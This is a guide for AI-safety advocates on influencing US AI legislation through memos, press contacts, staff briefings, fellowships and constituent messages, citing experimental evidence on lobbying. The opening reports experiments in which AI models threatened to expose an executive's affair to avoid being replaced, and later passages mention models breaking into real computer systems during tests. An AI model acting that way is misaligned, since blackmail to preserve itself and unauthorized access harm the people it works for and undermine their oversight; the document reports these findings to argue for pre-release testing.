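Transformer's June 2025 issue gives an example of a technical finding that reached Congress. Anthropic had found that, in some experiments, models from all the major AI companies would use deception, blackmail and corporate espionage to achieve their goals. In the best-known version, a model controlling a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. At a House hearing that week, Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, brought up an earlier blackmail experiment with Anthropic's model Claude.

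The finding got attention, but policy staff also need a specific request. The experiment supports testing much better than it supports a ban, because it shows that a test can reveal blackmail by an AI model before release. It does not show how often models would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. A suitable request is therefore the federal testing role that Senator Maria Cantwell wants, addressed to the Commerce Committee aide who will write it into the chair's bill.

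A plain-language summary of the paper would not be enough. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, points out that language models can already produce such summaries on demand. They do not replace a policy brief that connects the evidence to a decision. The first page of a two-page memo could begin like this:

> The chair's AI bill should direct the Center to test whether AI models deceive or threaten the people in charge of them, before companies release the models. In 2025 Anthropic tested leading models in a fictional company, and some threatened to expose an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. Models from every major developer sometimes behaved in harmful ways to achieve their goals. The researchers designed the situation to leave the models few other options, and the tests do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

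The limits belong on the first page because opponents will call the experiment contrived, and an aide should hear that objection from the advocate first. The rest of the page can explain why the behavior matters for a company that lets an AI model handle its email. The second page should have the proposed wording, the likely cost, an answer to Senator John Thune's worry about executive power, and the name of a researcher who will take calls. The statistics and the review of earlier work can stay in the paper, with a link to it.

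One of the original researchers should check the memo, because short versions of a finding easily lose a qualification. For example, "AI blackmailed its developers" leaves out that the company and everyone in it were fictional.

An article for Lawfare needs a different subject but the same request. It could cover whether Congress can require tests before release without letting an agency block a model, one of the disputes that stalled the Senate talks in September 2026. The experiment would take two paragraphs. Most of the article would compare ways to write the testing requirement and explain the best argument against each.

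For Cogs of War, the author could turn to military purchases and ask the Armed Services committees to put the test in the annual defense bill. A pitch from an invented author might read:

> The military is buying AI agents that can read messages and act on them. In experiments, agents from every leading company have sometimes deceived or threatened the people they worked for. I spent three years testing such systems for a defense contractor. I would argue that the next defense bill should require these tests before the Pentagon buys an agent, and explain why laboratory scenarios can still be useful to commanders.

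The author should send the memo to the aide as soon as it is ready, because the bill's text may be final before an editor has read the article. When the article comes out, the author has a reason to write to the aide again. The author should keep the memo off the internet until then, since an editor may treat a memo posted online as already published.

### Becoming a source for a reporter

A news story can reach staff across the Capitol in a morning. In Avoq's 2024 survey, 59% of insiders said national journalists had a very or somewhat big influence on policy decisions, and 28% said the same of local journalists, according to PR Daily.

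A researcher can first list the five or six reporters who write about AI bills, starting with the bylines on coverage of the September talks. The researcher can then email one of them three or four sentences about a specific article and offer something the reporter could not easily get elsewhere, such as an explanation of what a technical term in a draft bill would cover or a correction to a company's account of an incident. Press releases rarely work as well, because every competing reporter receives the same one.

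Reporters on daily deadlines often need an answer within an hour or two. A researcher who replies quickly, admits when they don't know something and suggests a better expert is likely to get another call. An exaggerated quote may make it into one article, but a reporter who has to correct it will probably call someone else next time.

The researcher and the reporter should agree on terms before the researcher says anything sensitive. "On the record" means that the reporter can use the researcher's name and words. "On background" usually means that the reporter can use the information but will describe the source only in general terms, such as "a person who has seen the draft". "Off the record" means that the reporter will not publish it. Reporters don't all use these phrases in the same way, so it is safer to spell out the terms. The researcher also has to check what their employer allows,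 and should tell the reporter about any group that pays for the work.

Giving information to reporters can conflict with the rest of an advocate's job. An aide who shares a draft bill expects the advocate to keep it private, and if its wording appears in Punchbowl the next day, the aide will suspect everyone who had a copy. The advocate might gain a day of attention but lose access to the person writing the bill. It is better for advocates to give reporters their own research, not a committee's drafts.

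## Briefing staff and working inside government offices

An aide may never open a memo from a stranger, and one who reads it may have questions it doesn't answer. In a meeting, the aide can ask those questions, and the advocate can find out what the office is already working on. People with technical training can also work inside an office for a year as fellows. Experiments on whether expert information changes what legislators do have had mixed results, which seem to depend a lot on who provides the information and when.

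### Arranging the meeting

The right contact in a member's office is the legislative assistant who covers AI, and anyone can get the name by phoning. If a committee is writing the bill, its aides have more control over the text but less time for strangers, so an introduction from a member's office helps.

According to PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide*, written for volunteers new to lobbying, every citizen can ask to meet at least three offices: their representative's and both senators'. PauseAI advises using the request form on the member's website, allowing four to six weeks, and phoning if nobody has replied after two. If the hospital security chief in Ogden asks in the second week of December 2026, she can expect to meet Senator John Curtis's staff in January, when Commerce Committee aides will be writing the new chair's bill. A meeting a week or two before a vote, the minimum PauseAI suggests,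 is usually too late to change a bill's wording.

PauseAI prefers an online meeting with the Washington office to an in-person one in the district, because district staff mostly help residents with individual problems. That makes sense for a request about a clause in a bill. But some offices, especially Republican ones, may not offer online meetings, and a district visit is still a good way to show local support.

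Before the meeting, the advocate should look up what the member has said about AI, which bills the member has cosponsored and which committees the member sits on. PauseAI's list of relevant House committees leaves out Energy and Commerce, where the Republican leadership wanted to send the main bipartisan AI proposal of 2026. Checking which committee a particular bill is going to is therefore safer than relying on the list.

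The request itself can be very short. In May and June 2023, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety who writes as Orpheus had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff, after sending a mass email to aides who covered technology. Orpheus and hath, in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, describe an email with a line or two about the Center and a mention of the comments Orpheus was writing for a federal agency. The security chief could write:

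> I run computer security for a hospital in Ogden. Last summer, AI models from two companies broke into real computer systems during tests. Could I have 30 minutes with you in January to discuss a clause that would make companies report such incidents within 72 hours? I can meet in Washington or online.

### Thirty minutes with an aide

The table applies PauseAI's sample agenda to the meeting with Curtis's aide.

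| Minutes | Purpose | What the security chief could cover |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Introductions | Her job, her home in Utah, and thanks for Curtis's 2025 vote to protect state AI laws |
| 5–15 | The problem | The summer's incidents, and what happens on a ward when the computers go down |
| 15–20 | The request | "Would Senator Curtis cosponsor this clause?" |
| 20–30 | Questions | What Curtis is planning on AI, what would make the clause hard to support, and who else should see it |

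The aide probably can't answer the request on the spot, because only the member can commit to a bill. The last ten minutes of the meeting may therefore be the most useful. If the aide explains that Curtis dislikes new duties for small companies, the security chief can revise the definition afterward.

She should also mention the clause in the first few minutes, earlier than the agenda suggests. Leticia García Martínez briefs British lawmakers for ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she recalls one lawmaker who interrupted to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Since then, she has brought up next steps sooner.

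Aides often ask about topics outside the briefing. Orpheus got questions about deepfakes, how many companies build frontier models, and how to regulate without losing to China. An advocate needs to be able to answer each in a minute or say, "I don't know, but I'll find out." It helps to bring a second person, since the security chief knows hospitals and an AI researcher could answer the questions about models.

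### The page to leave behind

Orpheus's written comments ran to more than 20 pages, and Orpheus later wished they had been much shorter. Halfway through the trip, Orpheus started bringing a printed one-page summary. Many aides also asked for draft legislation, which Orpheus did not have.

A good format for the page comes from Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, a dissertation on how state legislators learn about bills. Zelizer gave them one-page reports that covered current law, the problem, the solution and the cost. For the reporting clause, the page could read:

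> We ask Senator Curtis to cosponsor, before the committee's markup, a clause requiring AI developers to report serious incidents to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation within 72 hours. During tests last summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic gained access to real computer systems without permission. A 2022 law on cyberattacks puts the duty to report on operators of critical infrastructure, not on the developer whose AI model broke in. The clause, printed on the back, includes confidentiality rules and gives no power to block a model. It would require eight staff at the Center, at a cost of about $2 million a year.

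The cost given here is invented. A real estimate should come from someone who has run a similar program, because an aide may repeat it to the committees that control spending.

Advocates should also check any ready-made material before handing it over. For example, Torres (2026) offers a printable briefing on AI safety and a cheat sheet for meetings, with advice from "140+ congressional briefings", but ControlAI gave those briefings in the United Kingdom.

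### Following up

PauseAI recommends sending a thank-you email straight after the meeting that repeats the request, another message two weeks later, and holding a second meeting after four weeks or more if there is something to discuss. The first email should also answer any questions the advocate could not answer during the meeting, because an aide who gets a quick and fair answer has a reason to ask again. Each later message should give the aide something new, such as a revised definition, a cost estimate or a summary of opponents' likely arguments.

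Staff are polite to almost everyone, so it is hard to tell from an aide's manner whether a meeting went well. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) looks instead for actions, such as an introduction to a colleague or public support for a campaign. For Orpheus, the best signs were aides sending questions or sharing work their offices were drafting. Only a minority of aides did either, but Orpheus thought most of the trip's impact came from them. Both advocates benefited from introductions, and García Martínez tries to end every meeting by asking who else might be interested.

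### What the 2023 meetings achieved

Orpheus had little policy experience and first consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. Most people in the field had never talked to congressional staff. One prominent person told Orpheus not to go, and others worried that a clumsy advocate could do harm.

The staff were more open than Orpheus expected. Few had firm views on AI risk, and many were grateful for someone to answer basic questions. Some were worried about extinction but had no plans to work on it. About 10% of the offices were considering introducing an AI bill or playing a central part in someone else's. Orpheus counted roughly four aides who cared deeply about extinction risk and could help move legislation, or about one for every 12 to 18 meetings. Orpheus thought finding them was probably the most valuable result of the trip. These are one person's impressions, and they include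 no evidence that any meeting changed a bill.

A reader who had tried AI policy work in Washington in 2018 objected that the account never mentioned committees or their chairs. They argued that a small share of members of Congress hold most of the power, and that the offices easiest to meet with are often the least able to change anything. Orpheus agreed that committees are extremely important for specific legislation, and added that a bill needs a committee member who will champion it.

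The objection is right for anyone who already has a clause, but Orpheus's aims in 2023 were broader. They were to raise awareness, get feedback on some early ideas and learn what offices thought, and meeting whoever replied was a reasonable way to do that.

Orpheus later wrote that there was less need to persuade offices that AI matters for national security. They need clear explanations of particular threats, and draft wording or a memo asking a specific agency to act. Orpheus also advised making the case in terms of American interests, because arguments about what is best for humanity often fail to persuade US officials.

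### ControlAI's briefings in Congress

ControlAI has tried broad outreach on a larger scale. It believes governments will not accept the downsides of preventing superintelligence until officials understand the danger, so it tries to brief as many of them as possible. By March 2026 it had briefed more than 90 congressional offices, according to Andrea (2026), or about one in six. ControlAI separately counts more than 100 briefings for members and staff since mid-2025. The two figures may largely overlap, because one office can have several briefings.

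Both figures measure effort. ControlAI has better evidence of results in the UK, where García Martínez reported in 2025 that one in three lawmakers publicly supported its campaign after a briefing. Andrea later put the share at about half, but gave no equivalent for Congress. The British rate may not carry over to Congress. García Martínez held 126 of 140 introductory briefings with lawmakers, while advocates in Washington mostly meet aides, who can't sign anything on a member's behalf.

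ControlAI's request is also hard for most offices to act on. The group wants a global prohibition, and it does not support measures such as a moratorium on data centers, because they would leave the risk of extinction in place. An aide who accepts the whole argument may still have no legislative text to take to a committee. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026, so ControlAI can now ask offices to support something more specific.

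### Leading with extinction or with nearer harms

Advocates disagree about whether to begin a meeting with the risk of human extinction or with harms people can already see. ControlAI's work in the UK is the best evidence for starting with extinction. When its staff showed a draft statement to parliamentary aides and lawmakers, they were told that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it, but more than 100 lawmakers eventually did. García Martínez starts with a 2023 statement by AI scientists and company heads that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. He hands over the list of signatories so that the lawmaker can see that the claim comes from Nobel laureates and the people building the technology, and not only from an advocate they have just met.

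An advocate who fears extinction but talks only about deepfakes may also lose an aide's trust when the real concern comes out. The choice of which risks to raise could affect the law too. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, worries that a popular movement will try to address everyone's complaints and drop extinction risk along the way, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Orpheus had mentioned loss of control over AI only as one item in a list of threats, and later regretted not emphasizing it more.

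The British success has limits. The statement asked the government to keep an existing promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems, which is much easier to support than a ban. Only 42% of the people in García Martínez's introductory briefings were members of the House of Commons, and the rest sat in the unelected House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. But eleven members of the Commons from three parties, including some who had signed the statement, went further and sponsored an amendment that treats superintelligence as a national security threat, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*.

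The first argument for focusing on nearer harms is that legislators need a specific problem to write a law about. In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said he was "freaked out" by frontier AI and called for regulation. A year later, as cochair of the House AI task force, he said in Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* that being scared was not enough to legislate, and that he wanted to hear exactly which danger a law was supposed to prevent.

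Some advocates also think nearer harms attract more allies. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that people worried about jobs or surveillance may well believe in the larger danger too, and that organized groups of these people will shape whatever Congress passes. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, is mainly concerned about extinction but thinks advocates have to take "side roads" to get to that subject. A 2026 trial by the Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, supports this view. Among 3,467 British adults, extinction was the AI harm that least increased willingness to act. The trial is better evidence about how to recruit the public than about how to persuade an aide, who has different reasons for acting.

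In experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Fears that one subject will crowd out the other may therefore be exaggerated. Members of Congress also discuss the two together. At a House subcommittee roundtable in April 2026, they raised AI-generated pornography and federal workers' use of chatbots, and the discussion also turned to existential fears, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026).

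The summer's security incidents are the best place to start in most meetings. They meet Lieu's demand for a specific harm, and the subject appeals to at least some Republicans. IAPP reported that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about one of the incidents. They also lead naturally to the worry that a more capable model could escape control altogether, and the advocate should still say plainly that this larger danger is part of the reason for the request. Someone asking for a ban on superintelligence will probably have to start with the risk of extinction, because the request makes little sense without it.

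The choice matters most when other people edit the clause. An aide who thinks of incident reporting only as consumer protection might limit it to products on the market, which would leave out tests. García Martínez advises deciding in advance which parts of a proposal are essential. Here, the words "during testing or use" are essential, but the deadline could move from 72 to 96 hours without much harm.

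### Experiments with lobbyists and legislative staff

A meeting with staff is worthwhile only if information can change what an office does. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested this in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. They worked with three lobbyists, who gave randomly chosen legislators policy information about real bills and budget items. In the first experiment, a legislative staffer gave other legislators the same information. The table shows how often legislators publicly supported a measure.

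| Who gave the information | How | Form of support | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen advocate for veterans | In person | Cosponsoring | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Legislative staffer | In person | Cosponsoring | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| A college's lobbyist, 2016 | Email | Tweeting | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| The same lobbyist, 2017 | Email and post | Tweeting | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| President of a college association | Email | Tweeting | 0% | 0% |

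None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. Lack of access does not explain this, at least in the first experiment, where the citizen advocate met 22 of the 24 legislators on his list. He was a disabled veteran who knew the legislature well.

The staffer seems to have done much better, and Camp and colleagues concluded that legislators trust staff more than lobbyists. But the staffer's briefings happened to cover two already popular bills unusually often. After the researchers adjusted for differences between bills, the staffer's effect fell from about 10 percentage points to 4, with a standard error of 3.1, so it could easily be due to chance.

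Stronger evidence for staff briefings comes from the same legislature a year earlier. Zelizer, then a doctoral student, worked as an intern for its bipartisan Veterans Caucus and arranged to brief 76 legislators on 16 veterans bills. Each legislator got briefings on four bills chosen at random. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1% of the others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The effect was concentrated among legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's bills.

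Zelizer told the legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills, and they seem to have listened to the details. One bill had a serious drafting error, and legislators whose briefings covered it were 17 points less likely to vote for the bill. This is a single case that Zelizer picked out afterwards, but it suggests that the briefings did more than remind people that a bill existed. The information also spread between colleagues. The effect on legislators who had not been briefed but shared an office with someone who had was nearly 80% as large as the effect of being briefed directly.

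### Matching researchers with congressional offices

Max Crowley, Taylor Scott and their colleagues tested a different approach in Congress through a program called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration. The program's staff ask an office what it is working on, then find researchers who study the subject, arrange meetings, and train the researchers to discuss the options without lobbying for any of them. *Helping Congress get the most from research* (2021) quotes Crowley as saying the aim was to help researchers respond quickly to lawmakers' specific questions.

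The team randomly chose which offices would receive this help during the 2019–2020 Congress. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) reports that those offices were over 20% more likely to introduce bills on children and families that included research evidence. Social Science Space's *Connecting legislators and researchers leads to policies based on scientific evidence* (2024) gives the increase as 23%. The offices put more evidence into the bills they were writing but did not introduce more bills overall. Their staff also reported valuing research about 7% more.

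The people who designed the program also ran the trial, and a bill that mentions research isn't necessarily a better bill. Still, the method takes researchers little time. In an earlier pilot, about 30 researchers spent some 288 hours answering 79 requests from ten offices, or less than four hours per request.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Camp and colleagues tested whether legislators would publicly support someone else's measure. Crowley's team tested whether offices would use evidence in bills they already wanted to write, which an office can do without changing its position.

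Timing may also explain part of the difference, because the lobbyists arrived when the measures were largely final. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbying may matter more while a bill is being drafted or amended in committee. Two of the experiments with colleges also left out party leaders because the lobbyist could not risk letting chance decide whether they were lobbied, and the last one excluded key committee leaders too. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the people most able to change a bill's text.

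Trust probably matters too. According to Penn State's *Connecting researchers and legislators can lead to policies that reflect scientific evidence*, lawmakers generally consider university researchers more reliable and impartial than lobbyists and think tanks, and trust them most when they are not promoting an agenda. But the direct evidence is limited. Only one experiment compared a lobbyist with a staffer on the same bills, and the difference could be due to chance. Personal relationships may also matter. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment in which lobbying changed legislators' positions when the lobbyist took their staff to dinner, but not when they met in the capitol. Congressional gift rules generally stop registered lobbyists from paying for such dinners.

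An advocate promoting a clause is in much the same position as the lobbyists, so it makes sense to go early, start with offices that already lean toward the idea, and ask what they need before making the request. It also helps to have different people ask for support and answer technical questions. The security chief can ask Curtis to cosponsor the clause, while an independent researcher answers his aide's technical questions, even when the answers weaken the case for it. If an advocacy group pays that researcher, the aide should know.

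### Fellowships

A fellowship lets a technical expert work inside a government office, usually for about a year, while an outside program pays most or all of the salary. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to Congress since the 1970s, and TechCongress sends people who work in technology. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places AI and biosecurity experts, though critics object to how such fellowships are funded.

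Fellows do much of the work of a legislative assistant, including writing memos, drafting bill text and hearing questions, and meeting outside groups. Orpheus put fellows near the bottom of an office's hierarchy, but noted that some have a lot of influence because senior staff trust them as the expert on a subject. Before anyone outside the office sees a draft, a fellow who has tested AI models could notice that a definition leaves out tests.

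Fellows cannot commit the member to anything, and they must work on the member's priorities. A fellow who joined to reduce catastrophic risk may spend months on online fraud. House ethics rules also bar fellows from duties that would benefit their sponsoring organization. A fellow who passes drafts to former colleagues will lose the office's trust. A fellowship is a poor fit for someone who mainly wants to campaign for a particular bill.

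Zelizer's study is about as close as the experiments come to testing a fellowship, since Zelizer worked inside a state legislature for a group that members of both parties trusted. But the briefings were on veterans bills, which few people oppose in principle. AI bills are more divisive, and nobody has randomly assigned AI fellows to congressional offices. Legislators do seem to want fellows. In *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, a study of health policymaking, participants supported policy fellowships, and one said, "It would be great if academics contacted us more".

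Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, has worked as an AI policy advisor in the Senate. In *AI Governance and Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor* (Booth, 2025), Booth concentrated on laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, such as consumer protection rules in finance, and on the gaps that only new legislation can fill. Booth also stressed that computer scientists and policymakers need to work together. A researcher who joins an office can treat any AI proposal the same way, by checking what existing law covers and drafting only what is missing. For example, existing law lacks a duty on developers to report incidents.

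Fellowship programs usually choose fellows months in advance, so someone who applies now will arrive too late to help write the first AI bills of 2027. Advocates can still look for fellows already working in Congress, who are more likely than most aides to understand a technical paper and may know which colleague is writing a bill.

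## Constituent messages and local groups

Constituents can write to or phone their members of Congress without knowing much about AI or traveling to Washington. One message rarely changes anything, but a few dozen different ones from the member's state might, especially on a subject the office seldom hears about. Field experiments in state legislatures support this, but nobody has run a similar test on Congress, where offices get far more mail.

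### How an office handles a message

Most messages reach a member through a form on the member's website, which asks for the sender's address. Staff check the address first because they serve one state or district. Many state legislative offices discard messages from non-constituents, according to Faunalytics' *Communicating With U.S. Legislators*.

An intern or legislative correspondent then records the message in a database under a subject and a position, such as "AI regulation, supports". Software can group messages with the same wording, so staff can answer a thousand of them with one letter. The correspondent drafts a reply, often by adapting one the office has already approved. Staff may record a phone call only as a mark on a tally sheet.

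Members read very little of this mail themselves. Many offices give the member a regular summary of how many people wrote about each subject and what they wanted, sometimes with a few memorable letters attached. If a constituent sends a three-page essay on AI alignment, the summary may count them only as one more person "concerned about AI". Other offices have no reliable way to get this information to the member.

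A sender can make the sorting easier by giving a full address, making one request and naming the bill by its number, since several AI bills may have similar titles. The message should also give a personal reason, because that is the part a correspondent might copy out for the legislative assistant. Suppose the 72-hour reporting clause is now in a Senate bill. An invented nurse in Utah could write to Senator John Curtis (the bill number is invented too):

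> I am a nurse in Provo, and my address is below. Will you please cosponsor S. 412, which would make AI companies report serious incidents to the government within 72 hours? When our hospital's computers failed last winter, we wrote medication orders by hand for nine hours. If an AI model breaks into one hospital's systems, other hospitals need to know that week.

The question at the end is useful because the correspondent can't answer it with a standard letter about AI and may have to ask the aide. The nurse should write several weeks before a vote, since offices can take that long to process their mail. If the clause isn't in a bill yet, she can describe it in a sentence.

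### Experiments with emails and phone calls

Daniel Bergan, who studies advocacy campaigns at Michigan State University, told MSUToday (2023) that coalitions in New Hampshire and Michigan had let him evaluate their efforts to get citizens to contact lawmakers. The New Hampshire coalition wanted smoke-free workplaces, and its email software let Bergan send supporters' messages only to a randomly chosen group of legislators. The experiment covered 120 legislators and two pivotal votes, according to Magee (2020) in *Experiments in Advocacy*.

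The emails raised support by about 20 percentage points, although each legislator in the group received only about three, according to the essay *Writing Your Representatives*. Bergan suggested in the paper's conclusion, reprinted in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), that phone calls might work even better because they are more personal.

Bergan and Rick Cole tested constituent calls in Michigan in 2011, during a campaign for a bill that would require public schools to have an anti-bullying policy. A consulting firm phoned residents, briefly described the bill and asked if they would tell their legislator to support it. The firm connected those who agreed to the legislator's office. The researchers randomly assigned the state's 148 legislators to receive either no calls or about 22, 33 or 65.

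*Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reported that legislators in the groups that received calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. More calls did not produce a larger effect. The experiment was too small to compare 22 calls with 65 reliably, but it suggests that the first few calls matter most on an obscure bill. Many of the callers had probably first heard of the bill a minute or two before calling, so they were not committed activists.

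Both effects were statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise. In a simple comparison of two groups of 60 legislators on an evenly divided vote, the margin of error is about 18 points, so an estimate of 20 points would be compatible with a true effect anywhere from 2 to 38. Adjusting for legislators' parties and past votes can narrow that range, but probably not enough to show whether emails or calls work better. Each experiment also covered only one issue in one state.

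Still, the results look better than those for expert lobbying, since the lobbyists in *Limits of Lobbying* had no detectable effect on legislators' positions.

### Telling legislators what their district thinks

Constituent messages may work partly because legislators often don't know what voters want. In a 1963 study, the political scientists Warren Miller and Donald Stokes compared opinion in congressional districts with what the representatives believed it to be. The correlation was 0.63 on civil rights, then the subject of intense public argument, but only 0.19 on foreign affairs and 0.17 on social welfare. A technical question such as who should receive AI incident reports is probably more like the last two.

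Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, tested whether legislators vote differently when they are told what their constituents think. They polled 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in summer 2008, then sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinion.

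A later reanalysis by Coppock suggested that the information had also spread between legislators, which would have made the total effect nearly twice as large. Coppock withdrew that conclusion in *Information Spillovers* (2016) after finding a coding error. The correction does not affect the original result.

Getting an office to look at a poll can be hard, however. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter ran two experiments inviting legislative staff to view data on their constituents' opinions. Only 11% opened the data in one experiment and 2.3% in the other, according to PoliSciData, and those who did were no better at judging what their constituents thought. An advocate who pays for a Utah poll on incident reporting should therefore bring the main result to a meeting on paper, since emailing a link is unlikely to be enough.

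Unlike a letter-writing campaign, a poll also risks showing that voters oppose the request. In New Mexico, the poll results moved legislators toward whatever their district wanted.

### From state legislatures to Congress

The legislators in the state experiments represent far fewer people than members of Congress do. The district sizes in the table are approximate and are for lower chambers. The figure for congressional mail comes from *Writing Your Representatives* and dates from 2013.

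| Legislature | People per member | Messages | Effect on votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 3,000 | About 3 emails in the experiment | 20 points |
| Michigan | 90,000 | 22 to 65 calls in the experiment | 11 to 12 points |
| US House | 760,000 | 1,000 to 1,500 a week in ordinary mail | Not tested |

If influence depends on the share of constituents who get in touch, three emails in New Hampshire would be equivalent to about 760 messages to a US House member, and 22 calls in Michigan to about 190. For Curtis, who represents roughly 3.5 million people, the equivalent would be between 860 and 3,500. These rough guesses give a local group some idea of how many messages it might need.

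The real numbers could be higher. Bergan warned that the effect would presumably be smaller on well-publicized issues that divide the parties than on the anti-bullying bill, about which few people had strong views. Preemption of state AI laws has become a prominent dispute, and a few hundred messages are unlikely to sway a senator who has already taken a side. They might still sway a senator on a more obscure issue, such as a reporting deadline.

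*Writing Your Representatives* estimates how many messages are needed to change the outcome of a vote. Its median estimate is 17,000 for the Michigan legislature and 2.2 million for Congress, with a 90% range of 810,000 to 17 million for Congress. Under this model, a campaign of 19,000 messages has about a 1% chance of changing a vote in Congress. The essay values the time spent writing 2.2 million messages at $58 million, with a range of $4 million to $500 million.

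Ranges that wide show how little anyone knows. The model also covers only final votes, but messages may be most useful earlier, for persuading one undecided committee member to cosponsor a clause while aides are still writing the text.

One encouraging example comes from Congress. In 1984 the House voted 323 to 53 for a $10 billion program to clean up hazardous waste, but the Senate did not act. A similar bill met strong opposition in 1985, and a much weaker one replaced it. The Sierra Club then mobilized its members in more than 200 congressional districts. After five months of pressure, the House passed a stronger version by 391 to 33.

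The political scientists Linda Fowler and Ronald Shaiko described this campaign in 1987. The campaign may have decided the outcome, but most of the House had already voted for a strong bill once. Members are easier to bring back to an old position than to win over to a new one.

### What congressional staff say about messages

The Congressional Management Foundation has asked congressional staff about constituent mail for years. For *Communicating with Congress* (2011), it surveyed 260 staff in late 2010. It asked 194 of them, all senior managers or people who handled mail, how much various kinds of contact would influence a member undecided on an issue. The table gives some of their answers.

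| Contact with the Washington office | A lot of influence | Some influence |
|---|---|---|
| Visit from a constituent | 46% | 51% |
| Contact from a constituent who represents others | 36% | 60% |
| Personal letter by post | 20% | 70% |
| Personal email | 19% | 69% |
| Phone call | 14% | 72% |
| Visit from a lobbyist | 8% | 74% |
| Form letter by post | 1% | 53% |
| Form email | 1% | 50% |

Staff saw almost no difference between post and email, so there is little reason to send a message by post. The second row is relevant to members of local groups, since a person who speaks for a church, a union or a nurses' association seems to have more influence than someone writing alone.

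In another of the foundation's surveys, about 70% of offices said that if the member was undecided, fewer than 50 personal messages could be enough for them to consider doing what the writers asked. A determined group can send that many in a few weeks. But considering a request is far from agreeing to it, and nobody checked what the offices did when 50 such messages arrived. The figure is also well below the 190 to 760 messages that the state experiments would suggest for a House member.

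Like the Public Affairs Council's poll, these surveys rely on staff to judge their own offices. *Writing Your Representatives* reports that lobbyists, by contrast, say policymakers pay more attention to lobbyists than to constituents, but lobbyists have their own reasons to say that. The Congressional Management Foundation's sponsors may also have an interest in the answer. For example, Broadnet, which sells telephone town halls to politicians and advocacy groups, helped pay for the foundation's *Citizen-Centric Advocacy*, which draws on nine staff surveys from 2004 to 2015.

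The surveys are more convincing about what makes a message useful, since staff have less reason to flatter anyone about that. In *Citizen-Centric Advocacy*, 91% of staff said it would help to know how a bill would affect their district or state, but only 9% received that information frequently. For personal stories, the figures were 79% and 18%. In the 2010 survey, 77% of the staff who handled mail found local effects helpful, 74% valued the writer's reasons, and 48% valued personal stories. The nurse could therefore strengthen the message by also mentioning how many Utah hospitals had lost their computers to an attack.

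### Form messages and ControlAI's campaign

A form message is a prewritten message that many constituents send with little or no change. Form messages may make up as much as 90% of the mail legislators receive. Advocacy groups like them because a supporter can send one in about two minutes, while a personal letter takes perhaps ten times as long.

Staff pay some attention to form messages, as the table shows, but they distrust them. In the 2010 survey, 53% believed that most identical form messages were sent without the constituent's knowledge or approval. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, a 2017 study based on a survey of state legislators, found that a higher volume of messages had no effect on legislators' responsiveness on prominent issues and reduced it on obscure ones. The study's explanation is that an extra email now costs almost nothing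 to produce, so legislators judge messages by whether they trust the source.

The New Hampshire experiment doesn't fit this view well. Its emails were probably mostly form messages, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, yet they still seem to have changed votes. But each legislator received only about three emails, so they may not have noticed that the wording was the same. A group with a few hundred supporters that is trying to influence an obscure clause should probably ask a few of them to write their own messages, and save form messages for a final vote on a well-known bill.

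In the largest message campaign described here, ControlAI has helped people send more than 195,000 messages urging elected officials to support its proposed ban on superintelligence. Supporters can use its prewritten letter or write their own. The prewritten letter raised general concern about extinction and named no bill, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, so the staff logging it would have had little to record except worry about AI.

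If every message had gone to Congress and been divided equally among its 535 members, each would have received about 365, or roughly two days' mail at the 2013 rate. Spread over more than a year, they would be easy to miss. If the same number had gone to the 28 or so members of the Senate Commerce Committee, each would have received nearly 7,000. But ControlAI could not simply redirect the messages, because those from outside a senator's state count for little.

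Spreading messages widely fits ControlAI's plan to brief as many offices as possible, since a few letters arriving regularly might make an office more willing to meet. ControlAI could test this by asking supporters in randomly chosen districts to write, then comparing the share of offices that agree to meet there with the share in other districts.

### Machine-written letters

In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the rest. Legislators replied to the GPT-3 emails only about two percentage points less often than to the student emails.

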